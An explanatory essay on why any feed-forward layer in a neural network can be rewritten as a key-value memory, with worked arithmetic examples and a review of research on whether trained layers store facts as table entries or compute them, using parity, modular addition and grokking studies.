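# Why any neural layer can be redescribed as a key-value memory

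## Neural layers, lookup tables and the question

A feed-forward layer is one of the two main parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers often call these layers key-value memories, which compare an input with a set of keys and return a blend of the values paired with those keys. The phrase became common after *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined the layers of a trained language model. It can be used to make two quite different claims, and telling them apart requires knowing something about what such a layer computes and what a memory is.

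### Vectors, weights and hidden units

A neural network works on lists of numbers, called vectors. The basic operation on two vectors of equal length is the dot product, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. For (2, 1) and (3, 4) that gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The dot product is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) therefore introduces it as a similarity score.

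The dot product is a rough measure of how closely two vectors match, because it depends on their lengths as well as their directions. The vector (2, 1) scores 5 against itself, 0 against the perpendicular vector (−1, 2) and −5 against its opposite, (−2, −1). But it scores 12 against (6, 0), which points in a different direction and is longer.

A neural network is built from units. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* define a unit as taking a weighted sum of its inputs, adding a constant (the bias) and passing the result through a nonlinear activation function. The weighted sum is the dot product of the input and the unit's own weights. The original transformer's activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with ReLU therefore outputs zero unless the dot product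 exceeds a threshold set by the bias.

A two-layer perceptron puts many such units side by side. It multiplies its input by one matrix (a rectangular grid of weights), applies the activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Multiplying a vector by a matrix amounts to taking a batch of dot products, one for each number in the result. The numbers between the two matrices are the hidden units, also called neurons, and the number that a hidden unit takes on a given input is its activation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write the whole function in one line:

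FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the matrices, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and taking the maximum with zero is the ReLU.

A small example without biases shows the steps. The input is (2, 1), and three hidden units have input weights (1, 1), (1, −3) and (0, 2). The dot products are 3, −1 and 2, so the activations after the ReLU are 3, 0 and 2. The second matrix computes the first output number with the weights (1, 5, 0) and the second with (0, 5, 2), which gives an output of (3, 4). The middle hidden unit has the largest output weights but contributes nothing, because its activation is zero. If the input changes to (2, 0), the activations become 2, 2 and 0, and the middle unit supplies most of the new output, (12, 10).

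The activation function lets different inputs activate different hidden units. Without it, a single matrix could replace W₁ and W₂, since (xW₁)W₂ equals x(W₁W₂). The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts text well.

### Where feed-forward layers sit in a transformer

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, which Jurafsky and Martin put at 12 to 96 or more. Every block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

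Attention moves information between positions in the text. Jurafsky and Martin show why this is necessary with the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired", or "too wide". The vector for "it" must include information from "chicken" in the first case and from "road" in the second, and attention is the only part of the block that can supply that information.

The feed-forward layer is a two-layer perceptron that works on one position at a time. Each layer has its own weights and uses them at every position. In the original transformer, it takes a vector of 512 numbers, computes 2,048 hidden units and returns 512 numbers. Its two matrices hold about 2.1 million weights, compared with about one million in the four matrices of an attention layer of the same width. That proportion is typical. Geva and colleagues put the feed-forward share at two-thirds of a transformer's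 parameters. Many recent models use a variant with a third matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes this matrix as a gate that scales each hidden unit up or down.

Both kinds of layer add their output to a running vector that the model keeps for each position, the residual stream. If x is that vector when it enters a block, then, leaving aside a rescaling step before each layer, the block does two additions:

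x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The attention layer in the first line also uses the vectors at other positions, while the feed-forward layer in the second line takes only x′ as input. The next block starts from x″. Nothing overwrites the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it.

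When a feed-forward layer is described as a memory, it works on a single position but can respond to features of the whole preceding text. By the time the vector for "it" reaches the layer, for example, attention may have added much about chickens and tiredness. The layer's output is one term in a sum to which dozens of other layers contribute, so later layers can reinforce or cancel it before the model produces an answer.

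### From lookup table to soft memory

A passenger can find the price of a train trip in a fare table by looking up the row for one town and the column for the other. A taximeter calculates a price by adding a set amount per kilometre to a fixed charge. The two prices might be identical on trips that both methods cover, and then nobody could tell from the receipts alone which method produced them. But if a station opened last week, the table has no entry for it, while the meter can still calculate a fare. A table of every pair among 100 stations also needs 4,950 entries, and one for 1,000 stations needs 499,500, while the meter needs only two numbers.

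The fare table is a lookup table. It stores a separate entry for each input, or for each narrow class of inputs, so the user fetches the answer instead of working it out. A language model contains one undisputed lookup table, its embedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The model starts by selecting the rows for the tokens in its input. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this selection is also a matrix multiplication. If token 5 is represented as a vector with a 1 in fifth place and zeros everywhere else, multiplying that vector by the embedding matrix gives row 5. The same arithmetic can therefore be a lookup when the input has this special form. But the vectors in the residual stream are dense, with nonzero numbers nearly everywhere, so multiplying one by a matrix mixes many rows together.

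An exact table also suits neural networks poorly because training works by small adjustments, which need an output that changes smoothly, while an exact lookup either finds a match or returns nothing. The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* shows the usual remedy on a store with two entries, where the key 2 has the value 10 and the key 5 has the value 20. An exact lookup for the query 5 returns 20, but a lookup for 4 returns nothing because no key equals 4.

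The soft version scores every key by its closeness to the query, here using the negative of the squared distance. For the query 4, the key 2 scores −4 and the key 5 scores −1. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so the memory returns 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 20, or roughly 19.5.

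Neither entry contains the number 19.5. The memory returns it only because the query fell between the keys. How far the result is from the stored values depends on how sharply the scores separate the entries. Multiplying both scores by ten makes the memory return 20 to within a trillionth, which matches a table that always gives the nearest entry. Dividing them by ten makes it return about 15.7, close to the plain average of 15. "Soft memory" therefore covers a range of behaviour, from something very like a lookup table to an indiscriminate average.

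A key-value memory in a neural network works the same way, with vectors in place of single numbers. Every key matches the input to some degree, often measured by dot product, and the output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its key's match. Attention is designed as this kind of memory, and Vaswani and colleagues define it in terms of a query and pairs of keys and values. Attention computes its keys and values afresh from the text the model is processing, whereas the keys and values that people ascribe to feed-forward layers are weights fixed by training, so they are the same for every text.

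### Two claims in one sentence

The sentence "feed-forward layers are key-value memories" can mean either of these:

(a) One can write the function that a feed-forward layer computes in the form of a key-value memory.

(b) Feed-forward layers store items that the model learned in training, and fetch them when the input calls for them.

Claim (a) is about a formula, and it is as old as the transformer. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors pointed out that the feed-forward block can be interpreted this way. The formula is now standard background. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant* (2026), a study of how language models do sums, opens its technical part with it. A hidden unit's key measures how well the input matches a learned pattern, and its value is what the unit adds to the residual stream. The language of memory fits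 arithmetic awkwardly, because most people recall 6 × 7 but have to work out 623 × 48, and the formula does not distinguish recall from calculation.

Claim (b) is about what trained models contain. The online explainer *Understanding LLMs* makes this claim outright, describing the feed-forward layers as a model's "knowledge store". *MemoryLLM* (2026), which proposes a more interpretable design for these layers, likewise treats their matrices as a "neural retrieval memory".

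The two claims often appear together. In one sentence of their survey, Zhang and colleagues begin cautiously, noting that researchers "often" think of the layers as key-value memories, and end with the second matrix writing "the retrieved knowledge" into the stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is more careful. It writes the layer as a sum over hidden units, then offers knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of that sum.

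The two claims need different evidence. Anyone can check (a) with pencil and paper, but checking (b) requires examining what the weights in a particular model do. That claim also needs careful wording to be worth checking, because in a loose sense every weight in a trained network stores something left by training. Claim (b) is the stronger claim that particular items, such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, have their own places in the layer, and that the layer retrieves them rather than working them out.

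If (b) held throughout, a language model might be a giant lookup table, and its fluent replies would be no better evidence of thought than the prices on a station wall. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses this possibility as its null hypothesis and calls it Blockhead, after an imaginary machine that retrieves every reply from an enormous store.

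## Writing any two-layer perceptron as keys and values

Claim (a), that a feed-forward layer can be written as a key-value memory, takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. The same algebra applies to every two-layer perceptron, whether it is in a transformer or not.

### The derivation

Leaving aside the output bias for the moment, a two-layer perceptron computes

y = Vᵀ f(Kx + b)

Here x is the input, K the first matrix, b the list of biases, f the activation function and V the second matrix. Both matrices have one row per hidden unit. The small T stands for "transpose", which swaps the rows and columns of V so that the multiplication fits. (In the notation of the original transformer, K is W₁ transposed and V is W₂.)

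Row i of K, written kᵢ, contains the input weights of hidden unit i, so the unit's activation is

aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The last step multiplies the list of activations by Vᵀ, and there are two ways to do the sum. One can compute the output numbers one at a time, each as a dot product, as in the three-unit example of the previous section. Or one can go through the hidden units one at a time, multiply each unit's row of output weights vᵢ by its activation, and add up the resulting vectors. Both methods add the same products in a different order, so

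y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ

In this key-value form, each hidden unit i has a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a coefficient aᵢ that sets how much of the value goes into the output. In the earlier example, the activations were 3, 0 and 2, and the values were (1, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 2). The weighted sum is 3 × (1, 0) + 0 × (5, 5) + 2 × (0, 2) = (3, 4), the same output as before. The input weights are the most common choice of keys.

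Nothing in these steps depends on where the weights came from. The following layer has four hidden units and weights made up at random:

| Hidden unit | Key | Bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, −0.4, 1.2) | 0.1 | (0.5, −0.9) |
| 2 | (−1.1, 0.3, 0.8) | −0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.9, −0.5) | 0.6 | (−0.3, 0.8) |
| 4 | (−0.6, −1.3, 0.4) | −0.3 | (−0.7, 1.1) |

For the input (1, −1, 2), the first unit's dot product is 0.7 + 0.4 + 2.4 = 3.5, and its bias brings the score to 3.6. The other three scores are −0.3, −1.1 and 1.2. ReLU replaces the two negative scores with zero, so the output is

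3.6 × (0.5, −0.9) + 1.2 × (−0.7, 1.1) = (0.96, −1.92)

This layer is untrained and has no task, and its keys and values have no meaning. Describing it as a memory with four entries, two of which matched the input, is still exactly correct. Every feed-forward layer of a language model can likewise be described as a key-value memory before training begins.

Biases also fit this form. One can absorb a hidden unit's bias into its key by appending a 1 to every input and the bias to the key. An output bias is one more value, whose coefficient is 1 for every input. It is odd for a memory to return the same entry whatever the query, but the algebra allows it. Some recent models, such as OLMo, have no biases.

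The same layer can also be written with coefficients of different sizes. Doubling the first unit's key and bias and halving its value raises its coefficient after ReLU from 3.6 to 7.2, but the layer's output stays the same for every input. A coefficient therefore doesn't show how much a unit contributes unless the length of its value is also known. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this in one variant by rescaling all values to unit length and multiplying each coefficient by its value's original length.

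### Why the coefficients need not sum to one

Before transformers, researchers had built networks with much more literal memories. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, gave a network short stories and questions about them. In one story, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple, and the question is where the apple is. The network's soft memory holds two vectors for each sentence, one to match against the question and one to add to the output. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016) calls these two sets of vectors keys and values, and recommends designing the keys to match questions and the values to match answers.

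Geva and colleagues compared the formula for such a memory with the formula for a feed-forward layer and found that the only difference is that the memory uses softmax, while the layer uses ReLU or a similar function. This small change in the formula alters what the memory can return. The table below shows the results of applying three functions to the four scores of the random layer. One of them is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many transformers have used.

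| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.6 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 1.2 | | |
| ReLU | 3.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 4.80 | (0.96, −1.92) |
| GELU | 3.60 | −0.11 | −0.15 | 1.06 | 4.40 | (0.94, −2.21) |
| Softmax | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.00 | (0.41, −0.70) |

Softmax coefficients are all positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values, and each number in it stays within the range of the corresponding numbers in the values. The second numbers in the four values range from −0.9 to 1.1. The second number in the output is −0.70 with softmax and −1.92, well outside that range, with ReLU. A ReLU layer can also output zero, because all its coefficients are zero when no score is positive, whereas softmax coefficients sum to one even if every key matches badly.

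With softmax, raising one score also lowers the coefficients of all the other entries, while in a ReLU layer each coefficient depends only on the input and its own key. If the layer has no biases, doubling the input vector doubles the output with ReLU, but with softmax it concentrates the weight on the best match.

GELU departs further from the usual idea of a memory. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines it as s × Φ(s), where s is the score and Φ(s) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below s. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the result is negative for every negative score. It never falls below about −0.17. In the table, units 2 and 3 match the input poorly, and the layer subtracts a little of their values instead of ignoring them. Geva and colleagues describe the coefficients as non-negative,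 which is true of ReLU but not of GELU.

### From a remark to an architecture

The transformer's inventors noted the likeness to attention and also tested it. In "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", an appendix to an early version of their 2017 paper, Vaswani and colleagues replaced each feed-forward layer with an attention layer whose keys and values were trained weights instead of vectors computed from the text. Attention in a transformer runs several smaller operations, called heads, side by side. With 8 heads and 1,536 key-value pairs per head, the new layer had 2,097,152 parameters, exactly as many as the old one.

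On English-to-German translation, the altered model scored 25.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 25.8 for the original. A version with 16 heads and 512 pairs per head scored 25.9. Attention over fixed weights could therefore replace the feed-forward layer with about the same translation quality, but both altered models took 16 hours to train instead of 12.

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, went further and merged the feed-forward layer into the attention layer. They began with the same algebra, in which replacing ReLU with softmax and dropping the biases turns a feed-forward layer into an attention layer over fixed keys and values. They then added such fixed pairs, which they called persistent vectors, to the keys and values that attention computes from the text. A single softmax covered both sets,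 so the pairs learned in training competed for weight with those computed from the text.

On enwik8, a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, a merged model with 114 million parameters matched a transformer with 209 million. The merged model did poorly without any persistent vectors. Keeping the feed-forward layer separate and only changing its ReLU to softmax gave worse results than the full merger, so the benefit did not come from softmax alone.

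The paper also suggested that the persistent vectors might contain information that is useful whatever text the model is reading, such as "general knowledge about the task". This suggestion goes beyond the formula towards claim (b), but the experiments did not test it. They showed that an explicit key-value memory can replace a feed-forward layer with little loss of performance, which does not imply that ordinary feed-forward layers store recognisable items. Geva and colleagues made the same objection when they took up the idea, writing that the 2019 experiment reveals little about the role of feed-forward layers in a standard transformer.

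### Gated layers and the missing key

Most current language models no longer use the layer that these papers analysed. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested feed-forward layers that multiply two dot products for each hidden unit. The most widely used version, SwiGLU, computes

y = Σᵢ Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x) × vᵢ

Swish (or SiLU) is another smooth variant of ReLU. It dips to about −0.28 when its input is about −1.28, according to *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In a gated layer, each hidden unit has two input vectors, a gate vector gᵢ and a second vector uᵢ, and an output vector vᵢ. To keep the parameter count the same, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048.

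The gated layers predicted missing text slightly better. The average log-perplexity, a measure of error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation and attributed the success "to divine benevolence". The design spread anyway, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

A gated layer still outputs a sum of values weighted by coefficients, so the value half of the key-value form still applies. The keys are ambiguous because each coefficient depends on two vectors, and either could equally be called the key. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* uses "key" for the vector inside Swish, while *MemoryLLM* uses it for the vector outside and treats the gate as a reweighting of the match. Both describe the same function, so no measurement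 of the layer's behaviour could settle which label is right.

The coefficients can also be strongly negative. If the gate's dot product is 2 and the other is −3, Swish gives about 1.76 and the layer subtracts about 5.3 times the value. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a unit's gate vector detects that a verb should come next, while its other input vector and its value both point in the direction for the word "review". In that case, the unit strengthens whatever the residual stream already contains along that direction, positive or negative, so the same entry can push the prediction toward "review" in one context and away from it in another.

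Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ changes nothing, since the two minus signs cancel. If uᵢ is the key, its opposite would work equally well with the value reversed. In the 12 models they examined, they found many units whose two input vectors are nearly perpendicular but still seem to represent the same concept, as if the unit tested for it twice. Such a unit is better described by a pair of conditions than by a single key.

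### How far "any" reaches

The derivation works for any weights, any number of hidden units and any activation function. It requires only that the layer's last step be multiplication by a matrix, which is why the gated layers still partly fit. It covers only one two-layer perceptron, and a deep network contains many.

Suppose the output of the random layer, (0.96, −1.92), goes straight into a second layer, where one hidden unit has the key (1, −0.5) and no bias. The dot product of the output and this key is 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92. We can also calculate it from the new key's dot products with the first layer's values, which are 0.95 for unit 1 and −1.25 for unit 4. Weighting these by the units' activations gives 3.6 × 0.95 − 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.92. The second memory's query is therefore a weighted sum of the first memory's values, and no single entry in either layer determines the result.

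A deep network is a chain of memories in this sense. One could still write its final output as a sum over the last layer's values, but this would hide everything the earlier layers computed inside the coefficients. The chain is more complicated in a transformer, because attention adds information from other positions before each feed-forward layer. *MemoryLLM* points out that the input to such a layer is a mixture with no obvious meaning of its own, which makes it hard to say what the query to the memory represents.

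Chaining lookups can greatly improve accuracy. The 2015 memory network could read its memory several times, adding each result to the query for the next round, much as a transformer's layers add to the residual stream. When the answer to a question depended on one sentence, a single round had an error rate of only 0.8%. When it depended on two, as with Sam's apple, the error rate was 62% with one round and 15.6% with two. Each round was a soft lookup, but the second needed the result of the first in its query.

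A two-layer perceptron with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to within any margin of error, however small, everywhere in the region. George Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White's *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, both published in 1989, proved versions of this result, now called the universal approximation theorem.

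The 1989 proofs concern activation functions that level off at both ends. ReLU keeps rising as its input grows, but two ReLU units can be combined into a function that levels off, since ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 0 up to s = 0, rises to 1 at s = 1 and stays there. The theorem therefore holds for ReLU layers too.

For example, ten ReLU units can square a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025. Every unit has the key 1, and the biases are 0, −0.1, −0.2 and so on down to −0.9. The first unit has the value 0.1 and the others have 0.2. As the input grows, the units switch on one after another and each makes the output rise more steeply, so ten straight segments trace the curve. For the input 0.35, the first four units are active and the layer returns 0.125, while the exact square is 0.1225. Since all ten keys are identical, the threshold at which each entry begins to contribute distinguishes it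 from the others.

The theorem does not establish how many hidden units a function requires, which may be far more than any real layer has, or whether training would find suitable weights. It also applies only within the bounded region. For example, given the input 2, the squaring layer returns 2.9 instead of 4 because its output continues in a straight line beyond 0.9.

Writing a two-layer perceptron as keys and values does not restrict what it can compute beyond the limit already set by its number of hidden units. With enough hidden units, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Knowing that a layer has this form therefore gives no information about which of those functions it computes.

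## The same form holding a table and a calculation

The key-value form also doesn't show whether a layer stores its answers or calculates them. Two layers of this form can give the same answers in these different ways, as the fare table and the taximeter do.

### Parity by table and by counting

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, the parity of 1011 is 1 and the parity of 1001 is 0. The two ReLU layers below are invented examples that compute parity. Each takes n bits as separate numbers and returns one number.

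One layer is a table, with a hidden unit for every odd string, meaning every string with an odd number of ones. If p is such a string and |p| is the number of ones in it, the unit for p has these weights:

- The key has +1 wherever p has a one and −1 wherever p has a zero.
- The bias is 1 − |p|.
- The value is 1.

If the input is p, the dot product is |p|, and adding the bias gives a score of 1. Each bit that differs from p lowers the score by 1, because it either removes a one that would have added 1 or adds a one that is multiplied by −1. All other strings therefore score zero or less, and ReLU sets their activation to zero. Each odd string activates only its own unit, and even strings activate none. Half of all strings are odd, so the table needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ units.

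The other layer counts. All its units have the same key, (1, 1, …, 1), so every dot product equals s, the number of ones in the input. The biases are 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −(n − 1), and the values are 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. The output is

y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …

Between s = 0 and s = 1 only the first unit is active, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Above 1 the second unit subtracts twice as fast as the first adds, so the output falls back to 0 at s = 2, where a third unit turns it upward again. This zigzag continues, so the counter needs only n units to output 1 at every odd count and 0 at every even count.

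For two bits, both layers have two units:

| Unit | Key | Bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, entry for 10 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Table, entry for 01 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Counter, threshold 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Counter, threshold 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | −2 |

For the input (1, 1), both scores in the table are 0, so it returns 0. The scores in the counter are 2 and 1, so it returns 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The layers also agree on the other three strings.

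The table and the counter are still different functions. For the input (0.5, 0.5), both scores in the table are 0, so it returns 0, while the counter gets a count of 1 and returns 1. Neither answer is wrong, because parity is not defined for fractions. But the feed-forward layers of a language model work on dense vectors rather than strings of zeros and ones, so two layers that agree on a list of binary inputs may behave differently on the vectors they receive in practice.

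No unit in the counter contains the answer for any count above one, so the counter is not a table with an entry for each number of ones. If the input has five ones, five units are active and contribute 5, −8, 6, −4 and 2, which add up to 1. That count also covers many inputs, since 252 ten-bit strings have five ones. Still, a calculation can shrink a problem until a small table is enough. A layer that counted the ones and then looked up the count would need only 11 entries for ten bits.

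### What differs inside

With ten bits there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the two layers no longer look alike:

| | Table | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 512 | 10 |
| Inputs that activate a unit, on average | 1 | 512 |
| Inputs that go wrong if one unit is deleted | 1 | 1 to 1,023 |
| Examples that suffice to set the values | 512 | 10 |

The number of units is the most obvious sign of whether a layer holds a table or a calculation. Each extra bit doubles the table but adds only one unit to the counter, so at 30 bits the table has about 537 million units and the counter has 30. This sign is not fully reliable. It is weaker for small problems, as the two-bit case shows, and researchers have constructed layers that store more facts than they have hidden units.

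The second sign is selectivity. A unit in the table responds to a single input, whereas a unit in the counter responds to every input with more ones than its threshold. Deleting one unit from the table therefore makes one odd string look even and leaves every other output unchanged, while deleting the counter's unit with threshold 4 gives wrong outputs for all 638 strings with five or more ones. But deleting the counter's unit with threshold 9 affects only the string of ten ones, so deletion is informative only if one tries it on many units. Someone who tested only that unit would mistake the counter for a table.

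The last sign is how the layer handles inputs that weren't used to build it. A table with entries for 400 of the 512 odd strings gets the other 112 wrong. If the counter's keys and biases are already set, ten examples, one for each count from one to ten, are enough to work out its ten values. The layer then gives the right answer for the remaining 1,014 strings.

Training can produce either kind of solution. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learned to sort four data points into two classes. The networks could separate the classes along one direction, which takes two hidden units, or treat the task as exclusive-or (two-bit parity), with one unit per data point. They used two units when the gap between the classes was large and four when it was small.

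### Addition on a clock with 97 hours

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs to add, and the simplest table would have one hidden unit for each pair.

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) worked out weights that make a two-layer perceptron calculate the answer instead. The input is 194 numbers. A 1 among the first 97 marks a, a 1 among the other 97 marks b, and the rest are zeros. The output has a score for each of the 97 possible answers, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The activation function squares each dot product, which makes the algebra easier than with ReLU.

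The keys and values are cosine waves. Each hidden unit has a frequency k, which is the number of times its wave repeats over the 97 numbers, and two randomly chosen shifts, α and β. Writing ω for 2πk/97, the unit's weights are

- key entry for a: cos(ωa + α)
- key entry for b: cos(ωb + β)
- value entry for the answer c: cos(ωc + α + β)

The input is 1 in only two places, so the dot product simply adds the two marked entries of the key:

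cos(ωa + α) + cos(ωb + β)

Squaring this gives the square of each cosine plus twice their product. The product formula from trigonometry, 2 cos u cos v = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v), turns the last part into

cos(ω(a + b) + α + β) + cos(ω(a − b) + α − β)

The first of these two cosines is a wave in a + b. The key contains only separate waves for a and b, and squaring their sum produces this combined wave.

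The score for a possible answer c is the sum, over all hidden units, of the activation times the value entry for c. Applying the product formula again to the wave in a + b gives a term in which the shifts cancel:

½ cos(ω(a + b − c))

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 97, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, whatever the unit's frequency. If c is wrong, units with different frequencies contribute different cosines, some positive and some negative. The cosines for frequencies 1 to 48, counted once each, add up to 48 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. The other terms still contain random shifts, so they tend to cancel when the layer has many units.

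A clock with five hours is small enough to check by hand. On it, 3 + 4 = 2, and the only frequencies needed are 1 and 2. For the correct answer, c = 2, both cosines are 1, so the total is 2. For c = 3 they are about 0.31 and −0.81, so the total is −0.5, and the other three wrong answers also get −0.5.

No key in this layer singles out a pair of numbers. A unit's activation, averaged over all 9,409 pairs, is about a quarter of its maximum, whereas a unit in the simplest table would be active for only one pair. The layer can be written exactly as a key-value memory, but no single entry stores the fact that 60 + 50 makes 13. The layer produces that answer only by summing over many units, each of which also contributes to thousands of other additions.

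Gromov also found that ordinary training from random weights arrives at approximately this solution. With about half of the pairs as training data, the network first fitted those pairs while failing on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the held-out pairs suddenly jumped, a phenomenon called grokking, and periodic weights like those in the formula formed in the same phase. Making the layer wider added more copies of the same frequencies with different shifts, rather than new kinds of entry, and this made the unwanted terms cancel better.

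The same architecture can fail to learn any rule. For the formula a³ + ab² + b, also on a 97-hour clock, accuracy on held-out pairs never rose above 1%, even when the network was trained on 90% of the pairs. Most of the possible ways to fill in a 97-by-97 grid of answers follow no rule, so a network can get them right only by memorising the entries.

Layers with ReLU learn a cruder version of the waves. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 hidden units on 30% of the pairs, from 15 random starting points. The networks answered 99.98% of the held-out pairs correctly. Their keys were close to square waves, which switch abruptly between a high and a low level. An ideal unit of this kind is active only if both numbers fall where its waves are high, which is true of about a quarter of all pairs. Its value then raises the scores of a broad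 range of answers, and across many units these ranges overlap most at the right sum.

### Rules and exceptions in one layer

A layer can also combine a calculation with a table of exceptions. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) forced this combination by replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. They trained networks with 500 hidden units and a squaring activation on half of the 9,409 pairs. No rule could predict the roughly 1,650 random answers, so a network could reproduce them only by memorising them.

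The networks reproduced almost all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all held-out pairs correctly. Their hidden units fell into two groups, one with strongly periodic weights and one without. Doshi and colleagues then deleted units one at a time. When they started with the least periodic units, the network gradually lost the wrong answers it had memorised, while its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, it lost the ability to add but kept the memorised answers.

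These layers therefore contained some entries that contributed to a general rule and others that served particular training examples. The key-value form lists both in the same way. Telling them apart required a measure of periodicity, which was available only because Gromov had already worked out what the calculation should look like.

Doshi and colleagues found that weight decay could remove the exceptions altogether. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, which penalises solutions that need large ones. With enough of it, accuracy on the training data settled near 65% while accuracy on held-out pairs reached 100%. The network had stopped reproducing the wrong answers in the training data and gave the true sums for those pairs instead.

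Later work found a less tidy division. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks of up to 4,097 hidden units to add on a clock with 113 hours, and made as many as 80% of the training answers wrong. At 80%, the networks had fewer than 1,300 correct examples and more than 5,000 false ones, and their accuracy on held-out pairs suffered badly. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, sufficiently large networks became almost perfect at adding. A network made from the removed parts added poorly but still reproduced many of the false answers.

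Selecting whole units, as Doshi and colleagues had done, helped much less, especially when many answers were wrong. In these networks, the same unit apparently contributed to both the rule and the exceptions, and its key and value mixed the two. A correct division of a layer into calculation and table may therefore split individual entries instead of assigning each one entirely to one part.

The method does not strictly decompose what the layer did, because the activation function is nonlinear and so the two partial networks do not add up to the original one. It also requires knowing beforehand that the rule consists of waves. Liu and Lu found some sign that the method extends beyond two-layer networks. In a small transformer that had memorised all its wrong training answers, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights cut accuracy on those wrong answers to 36.8% and raised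 accuracy on held-out pairs from 76.8% to 87.8%.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a related result for models that learned to reason before they memorised wrong answers. Replacing a model's feed-forward activations with those from before memorisation removed most of the memorised answers and returned validation accuracy to 100%. The units that mattered most for memorisation had largely similar activation patterns before and after it, which suggests that the model stored the wrong answers by adjusting units it already used rather than setting aside new ones.

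### When held-out inputs mislead

Swaroop shows that perfect accuracy on training examples and failure on all others is not conclusive evidence of a table. With 30% of the training answers wrong, the ReLU networks scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, worse than the roughly 1% expected from guessing, so there was no sign in their answers that they had learned anything about addition.

Swaroop then read off each hidden unit's main frequency and shifts and replaced its weights with ideal waves with the same frequency and shifts. The rebuilt networks answered 95.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Networks rebuilt from random weights answered only about 1 in 97 correctly, so the procedure itself did not supply the ability to add. Even in networks trained without any wrong answers, the waves appeared early. When training accuracy first reached 99%, these networks got essentially no held-out pairs right,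 but their rebuilt versions got 85.2% right.

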